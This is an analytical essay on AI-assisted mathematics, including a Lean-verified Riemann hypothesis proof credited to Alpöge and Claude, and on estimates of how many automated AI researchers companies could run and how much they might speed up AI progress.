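On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and finding them internally consistent, but doesn't claim to understand any of them. This kind of check can find invalid steps in a proof but can't show whether the theorem matches its title.

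Another result from that month is better established. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, which remained open for only another month.

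### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

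Nobody can read that much code, but nobody has to. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

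- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

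Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, added that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not introduced an extra assumption. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, but he published the files and instructions so that others could repeat them. He also noted that the code proves the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

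On 22 November, the Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence against the proof. An error now seems very unlikely, but mathematicians lack an explanation. McBurnett quotes the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

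Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, describes who did what. The proof descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. If the polynomial has degree *D* and each of the *N* points is a zero repeated *m* times, then

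*N* ≤ *D* / *m*,

because a polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. A large *m* therefore gives a tight bound. But repeated zeros are a matter of derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge writes that he had steered the work towards combining two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that he found the right setting to try them in. The pair used these ideas to arrive at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed that, for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should have length √*X*. Alpöge writes that this proposal will astonish other mathematicians, and that there were tens of such moments.

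The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?* The comparison seems fair on the present evidence, but most of that evidence is Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, and he admits in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". A related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October also helped. Alpöge's timeline begins with that result and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

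Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in the 2040s, and just before the announcement their estimate was around 2035. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Claude itself gave a probability of 0.05% when someone asked it about a proof within a 40-day window. People who predict that AI won't soon solve a specific problem should probably not be very confident.

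### Choosing problems and forming theories

People chose the main targets of this work, often long before AI existed. The best sign that AI can judge which problems are worth working on is a modest one from August. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying it improved a bound in a closely related question about the zeros, from 41.6% to 67.2% according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It then volunteered to write up the finding and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Noticing that a by-product is worth publishing is part of what a good scientist does, but it is still a long way from deciding what a field should work on for the next ten years.

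AI systems regularly choose problems on a smaller scale. A long proof consists of many intermediate claims, and someone has to guess which are worth proving. Claude apparently made those guesses in the last part of the Riemann proof. The gap between AI systems and great scientists may therefore be narrower than it appears from looking only at who posed the famous questions.

The Riemann proof is also the best candidate for new theory. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other, and Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. But the proof is so long and rough that no one can tell yet how much of it will be useful elsewhere. Tao has also argued that mathematicians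 should give less credit for finding the first proof and more for finding the "right" one, which makes a result understandable. If people spend the next few years extracting a theory from the proof's 17 million lines of code, it will be hard to say whether they or the AI system formed it.

A human may have been close to proving the same result alone. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost 12 years on a different proof without AI and released a draft of over 900 pages on the same day. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If the draft is correct, Alpöge and Claude did something a human could also do, but much faster.

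### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test of originality. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The test would be much harder with a cutoff of 1904 than with one of 1911. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, the idea from which general relativity grew. Mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein had also predicted that gravity bends starlight, though his figure was half the one he obtained in 1915. A model with a 1911 cutoff would already have the question and the first step towards the answer in its training data.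 If the experimenter then asks for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, the model doesn't have to choose the problem either, so the test would mainly measure its ability to form a theory.

Elon Musk objected that this is a test for superintelligence. He has a point, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. But Einstein passed, and the stricter definition of superintelligence is an AI far beyond the best humans, so an AI that passed would only have shown Einstein-level ability in physics. Failure would be weak evidence about whether AI can automate AI research.

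Researchers have begun to build language models trained on historical text, but none is yet capable enough for the test to be informative. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a small language model, on text from before 1913, mainly so that historians could study how people of the period wrote and thought. It learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than a hundredth of what leading models use. A model that small could not do original physics even with modern training data, so its failure to discover relativity wouldn't show that language models lack originality. Success would also be hard to interpret, because a misdated book or a modern editor's footnote in the training data could contain the answer.

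Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot make leaps like Einstein's. An experiment published in 2025 by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives some support to this kind of doubt. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. Then they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and looked for the formula that best described its output. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network could predict orbits without having found the law behind them. However, the experiment doesn't show that a language model can never form a theory, because this was a small network that had seen only orbits and could not reason in words or test a hypothesis, as current AI systems can.

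Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. In his view, text leaves out most of what even a young child knows about the physical world. He wants AI to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, and to use that model to predict the results of its actions. He has founded a company to build such systems, so he has a stake in being right.

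One of LeCun's older arguments looks weaker after 2026 because it assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, a text of *n* tokens is sound with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. At one error per million lines, the same formula implies that all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would be right only about once in 24 million attempts. But Lean rejects a bad step, and the model can try again. LeCun's argument is stronger in fields that have nothing like Lean.

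### From mathematics to AI research

Patel can accept most of these doubts and keep his forecast. He agrees that AI's progress in mathematics leans towards results that are easy to verify, such as counterexamples. But he argues that AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians mostly want to understand, which is why the invention of group theory mattered more than the exact answer to a puzzle about dots. In his view, working through thousands of conjectures has limited value in mathematics, but the equivalent in machine learning would be very valuable.

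According to Patel, current AI combines enormous persistence with a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and these are the qualities that lead to success in AI research. His example is again the transformer. He relays an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, which lets a network draw directly on any relevant part of a text, as a way to carry information across long passages and to do more of the training in parallel. A tireless searcher might have put the pieces together in 2015. The example relies on hindsight, though, because a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick out the right pieces from many ideas that led nowhere.

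Ord's essay *Mathematics is more than proof* makes the opposing case. In a sentence Patel quotes, Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees hardly any sign so far that it can pose important questions or open up deep new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem even without being able to do those things.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks solving problems won't get AI very far. It is less convincing about AI research, because the Navier–Stokes problem specified exactly what would count as an answer, and people already had a strategy that had nearly solved it. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of AI research people can turn into problems like that.

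Some of the work of building AI systems has well-defined goals, such as reaching a given score with less computing power. In one way this is easier than proving a theorem, because a method that saves 2% is already useful, while an incomplete proof doesn't establish the theorem. But the feedback is worse. One independent checker verified the entire Riemann proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can be expensive. A model can also score better on a benchmark without being better at anything else.

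Wang made the most direct link between mathematics and AI research in his November post, where he claimed that AI research is easier than the Riemann hypothesis. This is surely true for humans, since thousands of people do useful AI research and the hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years. But a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. GPT-6, for instance, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still have trouble planning a wedding.

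Yudkowsky makes the inference more carefully. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Patel's case needs roughly the same premise. The premise is plausible for the parts of AI research where an experiment gives a quick and reliable answer, but much less certain for choosing which expensive experiment to run next, a choice that people at the AI companies still mostly make themselves.

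## How many copies of an AI researcher could run, and how fast

Once a company has an automated AI researcher, it could probably run at least hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Most published estimates for a single company are in the millions, though some have error ranges that span a factor of a hundred or more.

The number is so large because a model has to be trained only once, whereas each human expert takes years to educate. Training a standard language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. The computation that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore generate 60 trillion. If training took 90 days, the same chips could then produce about 670 billion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues put a researcher's workday at half a million tokens, so this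 would equal the output of 1.3 million researchers. The real number would be several times lower, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

### The calculation

The number of copies is the available inference compute divided by the compute that one copy uses at a given speed:

copies = *C* / (3 × *s* × *t* × *f*)

Here *C* is the number of operations the chips can perform in a day, *f* is the number of operations per token, and *t* is the number of tokens the AI needs to do one human workday of work. The speed *s* is 1 for a copy that works as fast as a person. The factor of 3 is there because a copy can run 24 hours a day, or three eight-hour workdays.

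*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, supplies realistic inputs. It estimates that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. It also estimates that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a workday's worth of METR's software tasks. At 500 billion operations per token and 2 million tokens per workday, the chips could do 10 million workdays' worth of these tasks each day.

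| Change | Workdays of work per day | Copies running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 3.3 million at human speed |
| Ten times as much reasoning per task | 1 million | 330,000 at human speed |
| A model that needs ten times as many operations per token | 1 million | 330,000 at human speed |
| Each copy ten times faster | 10 million | 330,000 at ten times human speed |
| All three | 100,000 | 3,300 at ten times human speed |

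Nobody knows how long an automated researcher would have to reason or how large it would be, so estimates could well be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Longer reasoning also makes each copy slower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a calculation on a personal website, assumes that an AI worker processes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second. At that rate, a copy that uses 500,000 tokens for a day's work finishes in under an hour and a half. A copy that uses 20 million takes 56 hours, about seven times as long as the person it replaces.

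### Published estimates and a measured number

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 the industry's chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. A few months later, Amodei described his "country of geniuses" in *Machines of Loving Grace* as millions of copies of one model, running on the hardware used to train it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate for *AI 2027*.

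| Estimate | Hardware | Workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Chips expected in 2027 | About 100 million researcher equivalents |
| Amodei, 2024 | One training cluster of about 2027 | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Dean, April 2025 | 6% of the leading company's compute in late 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
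| 01.me, March 2026 | The whole world's AI services | 6.8 million workers |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | OpenAI's inference chips | 20 million researchers (2 million to 200 million) |

The estimates differ mainly in how they convert tokens into human work. Epoch AI tried several conversions. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute and each of those words is equivalent to one of GPT-5's, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. The token counts from METR's tasks give 2.4 to 24 million. An older method, dividing the chips' computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000.

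Chan and colleagues get their higher figure from a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That token count doesn't show that the models' output was as valuable as a good researcher's work for a day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

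Dean's figure of a million copies instead assumes that AI researchers have already made the models much more efficient during 2027. In his scenario, the leading company uses the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100s, and 6% of them comes to about one per copy. Without the efficiency gains, that would not be enough to run the copies at such high speeds. His figure is therefore partly a result of the intelligence explosion, and using it as evidence that one will start would be circular.

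In practice, a company runs far fewer agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each averaged about 45 decisions an hour.

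At human speed, 30,000 agents working day and night would do 90,000 workdays of work a day, about 200 times less than Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI. The two numbers are compatible because Anthropic's figure covers one platform at a company that also serves customers, while the estimate covers what OpenAI could run if it used all its inference chips for research. Anthropic's agents are also not automated researchers, since none works fully autonomously. But the figure shows that a company can already operate tens of thousands of agents at once. In early 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that OpenAI envisaged hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months.

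### More copies or faster copies

A thousand copies at human speed and twenty copies at fifty times human speed do the same amount of thinking in a day, but they suit different tasks. Extra copies help when people can divide the work. One copy can test a training method with a high learning rate while another tests a low one, and thousands can look for bugs in different parts of a program. OpenAI's staff divided the Navier–Stokes problem in this way among separate groups of agents.

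Other work has to happen in order. A researcher who wants to know why a training run keeps crashing chooses each test based on the result of the last, and a theorist can't build on a lemma until someone has found it. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 20 of those days go to steps that each depend on the one before. Any number of copies working at human speed would still need at least 20 days, while a single copy working at fifty times human speed would finish the whole project in two. If the project also includes an experiment that occupies the chips for three days, neither more copies nor faster ones would shorten that part.

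This is why supporters care about speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander summarizes the scenario's argument that faster thinking should help even where additional researchers would not. The argument is sound for the thinking done between experiments, but how much of AI research consists of such thinking is still disputed.

Running copies faster reduces their number by more than the formula above implies. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many copies at once. A company therefore gets the most total output by running copies in large groups, with each copy at a modest speed. Smaller groups run faster but waste some of the chips' capacity. Aschenbrenner expected companies to accept this loss and run perhaps a million copies at 100 times human speed. Dean estimates the number of copies from how fast chips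 can read their memory rather than how much arithmetic they can do, and he expects specialised chips to help. Hardware has been improving in this respect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

Estimates of speed can also mislead, because an AI that thinks fifty times faster than a person may not finish work fifty times faster. Dean's fifty-fold speed means 500 words, or roughly 660 tokens, a second. If an AI running at that speed needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would finish a day's work in 20 minutes to 3.4 hours, or 2.4 to 24 times faster than a person. A better AI might need fewer tokens because it would make fewer false starts.

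### Whether a million copies equal a million researchers

Current AI systems do not meet the assumption that one copy equals one researcher. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real work from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. In early 2026, Ball complained that models became unreliable in experiments lasting several days and often failed completely at generating interesting hypotheses. These weaknesses affect when an automated researcher will arrive, but by definition such a researcher would no longer have them.

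A harder problem would remain. Even if one copy is as good as the best human researcher, a million copies may be worth much less than a million different researchers, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* judges estimate which of several methods will work best, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*. Their average is as accurate as that of

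*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about 9 independent judges, and a million are worth 10. The formula is about pooled judgment. It doesn't limit how much code a million copies can write, but if they all misjudge which code is worth writing, the extra labour won't correct the mistake.

The same problem affects repeated attempts. If a copy completes a month-long project half the time and failures are independent, ten copies will all fail only about once in a thousand tries. But if they all fail because they misread the problem in the same way, running more copies doesn't help. Even when failures are independent, someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

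Experiments on idea generation suggest that repetition is an obstacle. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. They used fairly simple prompts and a model from that year, so a current system might do better. Human researchers also share blind spots, because they have read the same papers and often studied under the same people, but they differ from each other far more than copies of one model do.

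Companies can make the copies differ by giving them different instructions or starting papers, or by training groups of them for particular specialities, as Amodei suggested. They can also run other models alongside them. Changing the prompts is easy but leaves the underlying model the same, while separate training uses more compute and loses some of the advantage of copying. Nobody has shown how much any of this reduces shared errors in long research projects. Chan and colleagues note that if the best work depends on rare talent, even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

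Copies also need to coordinate, because thousands of them will repeat one another's experiments unless they know what the others have done. AI has an advantage over people here, because copies can write to a shared memory and a company can train what one copy has learned into all of them. Anthropic let a group of agents share findings while they worked on an open problem in AI safety. But sharing can make the copies' errors more alike, because a wrong idea from one copy can reach all the others. A sensible arrangement might keep groups apart while they look for ideas and let them compare results later, much as OpenAI's staff did with the Navier–Stokes groups.

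### What the workforce would cost

Anthropic's safety experiment took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, running 30,000 agents day and night would cost $5.9 billion a year. Running a million would cost $197 billion, about five times the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. These sums are rough because one experiment may not be typical and a company pays less to use its own model than a customer would. Epoch AI estimated a lower cost for GPT-5, $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour. At that rate, doing the work of a million engineers around the clock would cost between $9 billion and $88 billion a year.

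Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a year later the $197 billion workforce would cost about $15 billion. But the trend is for a fixed level of performance, and a company trying to build the best possible successor would probably want to use its newest model, which may be larger and reason for longer. Automated researchers could therefore be scarce and expensive at first, then plentiful within a year or two.

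Chips are also needed for other work. Epoch AI thinks that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models in 2025, mostly for customers, and it reached its figure of 7 million workers by assuming that they could use all of that compute. At Dean's figure of 6% of total compute, there would be just under a million workers. Dean gives about 35% to experiments and 20% to generating training data. A company could take chips from customers, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next data centre. Ball expects dividing compute among research projects to involve a lot of internal politics, which he thinks will be much harder to automate than coding.

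## How much faster research goes when researchers are added

If an AI company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, its research would speed up, but probably by much less than a thousand times. Some of the new researchers would duplicate one another's work, and they would soon use up the easier ideas. Economists have a standard model of both effects, but the data are too poor to show how strong either would be at an AI company.

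### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how technology grows in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

*g* = *θ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *g* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is the efficiency reached so far, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from duplicated work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them run the same experiments or spend their time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team makes progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled.

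A workforce 1,000 times larger speeds up research by a factor of 1,000^λ:

| λ | Speed-up | Time for ten years of work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 3.7 days |
| 0.5 | 32 times | Under 4 months |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 15 months |

The calculation behind these figures holds computing power and the effect of β fixed, so it ignores the possibility that a larger team might have to wait for chips. It also compares two teams of constant size that start from the same point and look for the same ideas, so the ideas get harder to find in the same way for both.

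Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. A workforce that triples every year grows a thousandfold in 6.3 years, so a sudden thousandfold increase gives a company at once the growth it would otherwise have had over that period. Because staff numbers have been rising, a decade of progress at the recent rate is also much more than a decade of work by today's team.

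To see how far the sudden increase would take the company, suppose that the workforce stays constant afterwards. Progress falls back to its old pace when *A*^*β* has grown as much as *L*^*λ* did, which happens once efficiency has risen by a factor of

1,000^(*λ*/*β*)

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1, the larger workforce corresponds to a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or 6.3 years of progress at the recent rate. By the equation, the company reaches that gain in 11 months if λ and β are both 1, in 21 months if both are 0.5, and in 32 months if both are 0.3. These outcomes differ by a factor of three, whereas those in the table differ by more than a hundred, because here a lower λ comes with a lower β, so ideas get harder to find more slowly. In practice the workforce would also keep growing, since each gain in efficiency lets the company run more copies on the same chips.

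### Claims of compressed progress

The best-known claim is from 2024, when Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* that hundreds of millions of automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimated a decade's progress by extending the past trend in algorithmic efficiency, which his summary, For Our Posterity's *Situational Awareness*, puts at about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Over ten years, that compounds to five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain.

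Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100 million automated ones is a 100,000-fold increase, so research would at first go ten times faster even if λ were only 0.2. To fit Aschenbrenner's decade of progress into one year, though, that speed-up would have to last. If the workforce then stayed constant and the return to research were 1, the decade of progress would take about four years with a λ of 0.2, and one year or less only if λ were about 0.9 or higher. His claim therefore requires either very little duplicated work or, as he expected, AI researchers that keep improving during the year.

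In March 2025, Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI's contribution to research could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

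Their answer depends partly on how much better software can get before it reaches a limit. They asked various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the results. In the comments under the post, one of them conceded that the limit was much more uncertain than their simulation had allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". A wider range would presumably also put more probability on a low limit, which would end the process early.

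Forecasters in a 2025 pilot study were more doubtful. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* introduces the study by noting that some economic models predict many years of progress within months. The participants considered a much milder event, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These odds allow for the possibility that AI won't be able to automate research by 2029, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume that it has already done so.

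In November 2026, Patel forecast that one year would bring as much progress as the six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. That is harder to achieve than it looks, because much of the progress in those six years came from larger training runs. If training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, six years of both equal nearly 14 years of algorithmic progress alone. Automated researchers would have to produce all of that in a single year through better methods, unless their company also obtained far more chips.

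### Whether ideas get harder to find

The main evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made. In almost every industry, the number of researchers rose steeply and each one achieved less. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful replication of the paper, with data from China and Germany. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* finds the same pattern in complementary evidence from other papers.

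Chip research came to need 18 times as many people over those four decades, but chip density doubled about 20 times, a millionfold increase. If λ is 1, a β of only about 0.2 is enough to explain the need for more people. For the US economy as a whole, the central estimate by Bloom and colleagues is a β of 3.1, again assuming that λ is 1. The return to research is therefore about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. These returns are so far apart that the finding that ideas get harder to find is little help in predicting how much harder they will get to find in AI.

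Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both λ and β from the same data on the US economy, but couldn't separate them. Between 1948 and 2014, the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. When both rise at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 with a β of 4 fits as well as a λ of 0.25 with a β of 1. The 66 yearly observations therefore contain about as much information on the separate values as three independent observations would.

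The two pairs of values have the same return to research but imply very different effects from a sudden increase in labour. A thousandfold increase in the workforce initially makes research 1,000 times faster if λ is 1, but less than six times faster if λ is 0.25. Erdil and colleagues couldn't statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect. Few people would believe that, but they would need reasons from outside this dataset to reject it.

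### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues made estimates for five areas of software, which is closer to AI research. The ranges for the return to research in the table's last four rows cover 90% of the probability.

| Area | λ | β | Return to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.99 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
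| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 2.1 | 0.65 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, an optimisation method | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Most of these numbers rest on little data. In the last four areas, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for how fast software had improved over the whole period, and they measured research labour by counting paper authors. Their starting guess for both λ and β was very broad, centred on 1 with a 90% range from about 0.08 to 13. The single data point narrowed this substantially, but the 90% range for λ in computer vision still runs from 0.29 to 6. A thousandfold increase in the workforce would speed up research by a factor of 7 at the bottom of that range and by an absurd factor of 10¹⁸ at the top.

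The chess estimate is much better, because Stockfish has hundreds of measurements of playing strength and the effort behind it varied more independently of the results. With these values, a thousandfold increase in effort makes progress 15 times faster at first and produces a 300-fold gain before progress slows to its old pace. However, effort here means the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on a shared computer network. The best estimate of λ in software therefore describes the effect of adding experiments, which may differ from the effect of a company adding researchers without adding chips.

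For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, including computing power, and take both efficiency and effort to be tripling each year. Erdil and colleagues had tried this shortcut on Stockfish and got 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate.

The growth rates are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year for pre-training small models to 10 times a year for all the steps of building a model. If effort triples each year, these imply a return to research of between 0.4 and 2.1. A thousandfold increase in effort would then raise efficiency by a factor of between 13 and two million. An estimate of 1 is a reasonable middle value, but the range is consistent with both very little gain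 from the added labour and a transformation.

### From gradual growth to a sudden jump

Even perfect estimates from the past might not apply to a sudden thousandfold increase. The testing effort behind Stockfish grew only about tenfold in eleven years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their shortcut works only while progress is steady, and they don't expect it to hold if AI sharply speeds progress up. When a human team doubles in a year, its managers can choose whom to hire and find projects for the new people, and the company meanwhile buys more chips. None of that would keep pace if the workforce grew a thousandfold in a few weeks.

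The exponent λ might also change with team size. A hundred researchers can easily find a hundred different things to try, but most of a million researchers would probably find that someone else was already testing their good ideas. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and nothing suggests that these get weaker in larger teams.

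AI systems doing research could do better than human data suggest if they share what they learn and so duplicate less work. They could also think faster, which doesn't add duplication, so λ should apply only to the number of copies. Suppose a company gets its thousandfold increase in labour from fifty times as many copies, each working twenty times faster. With a λ of 0.5, the extra copies speed research up about 7 times and their speed another 20 times, for a total of about 140, compared with 32 if λ applied to the whole increase. Speed is the strongest reason to expect more from AI labour than from an equal number of humans, but this depends on the researchers not having to wait for experiments.

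### Better researchers and more researchers

All these calculations treat every researcher as equally good. Ord points out that models that count only AI's efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI companies can also make each copy more intelligent.

The lower λ is, the stronger the case for improving the quality of researchers rather than adding more of them. If replacing median research taste with top-level taste makes research four times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a company would need 16 times as many researchers to get the same speedup at a λ of 0.5, and about 100 times as many at a λ of 0.3. Researchers with good taste also need fewer chips because they run fewer useless experiments. And a company can give every AI copy the taste of its best model, whereas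 a human laboratory has only a few outstanding researchers.

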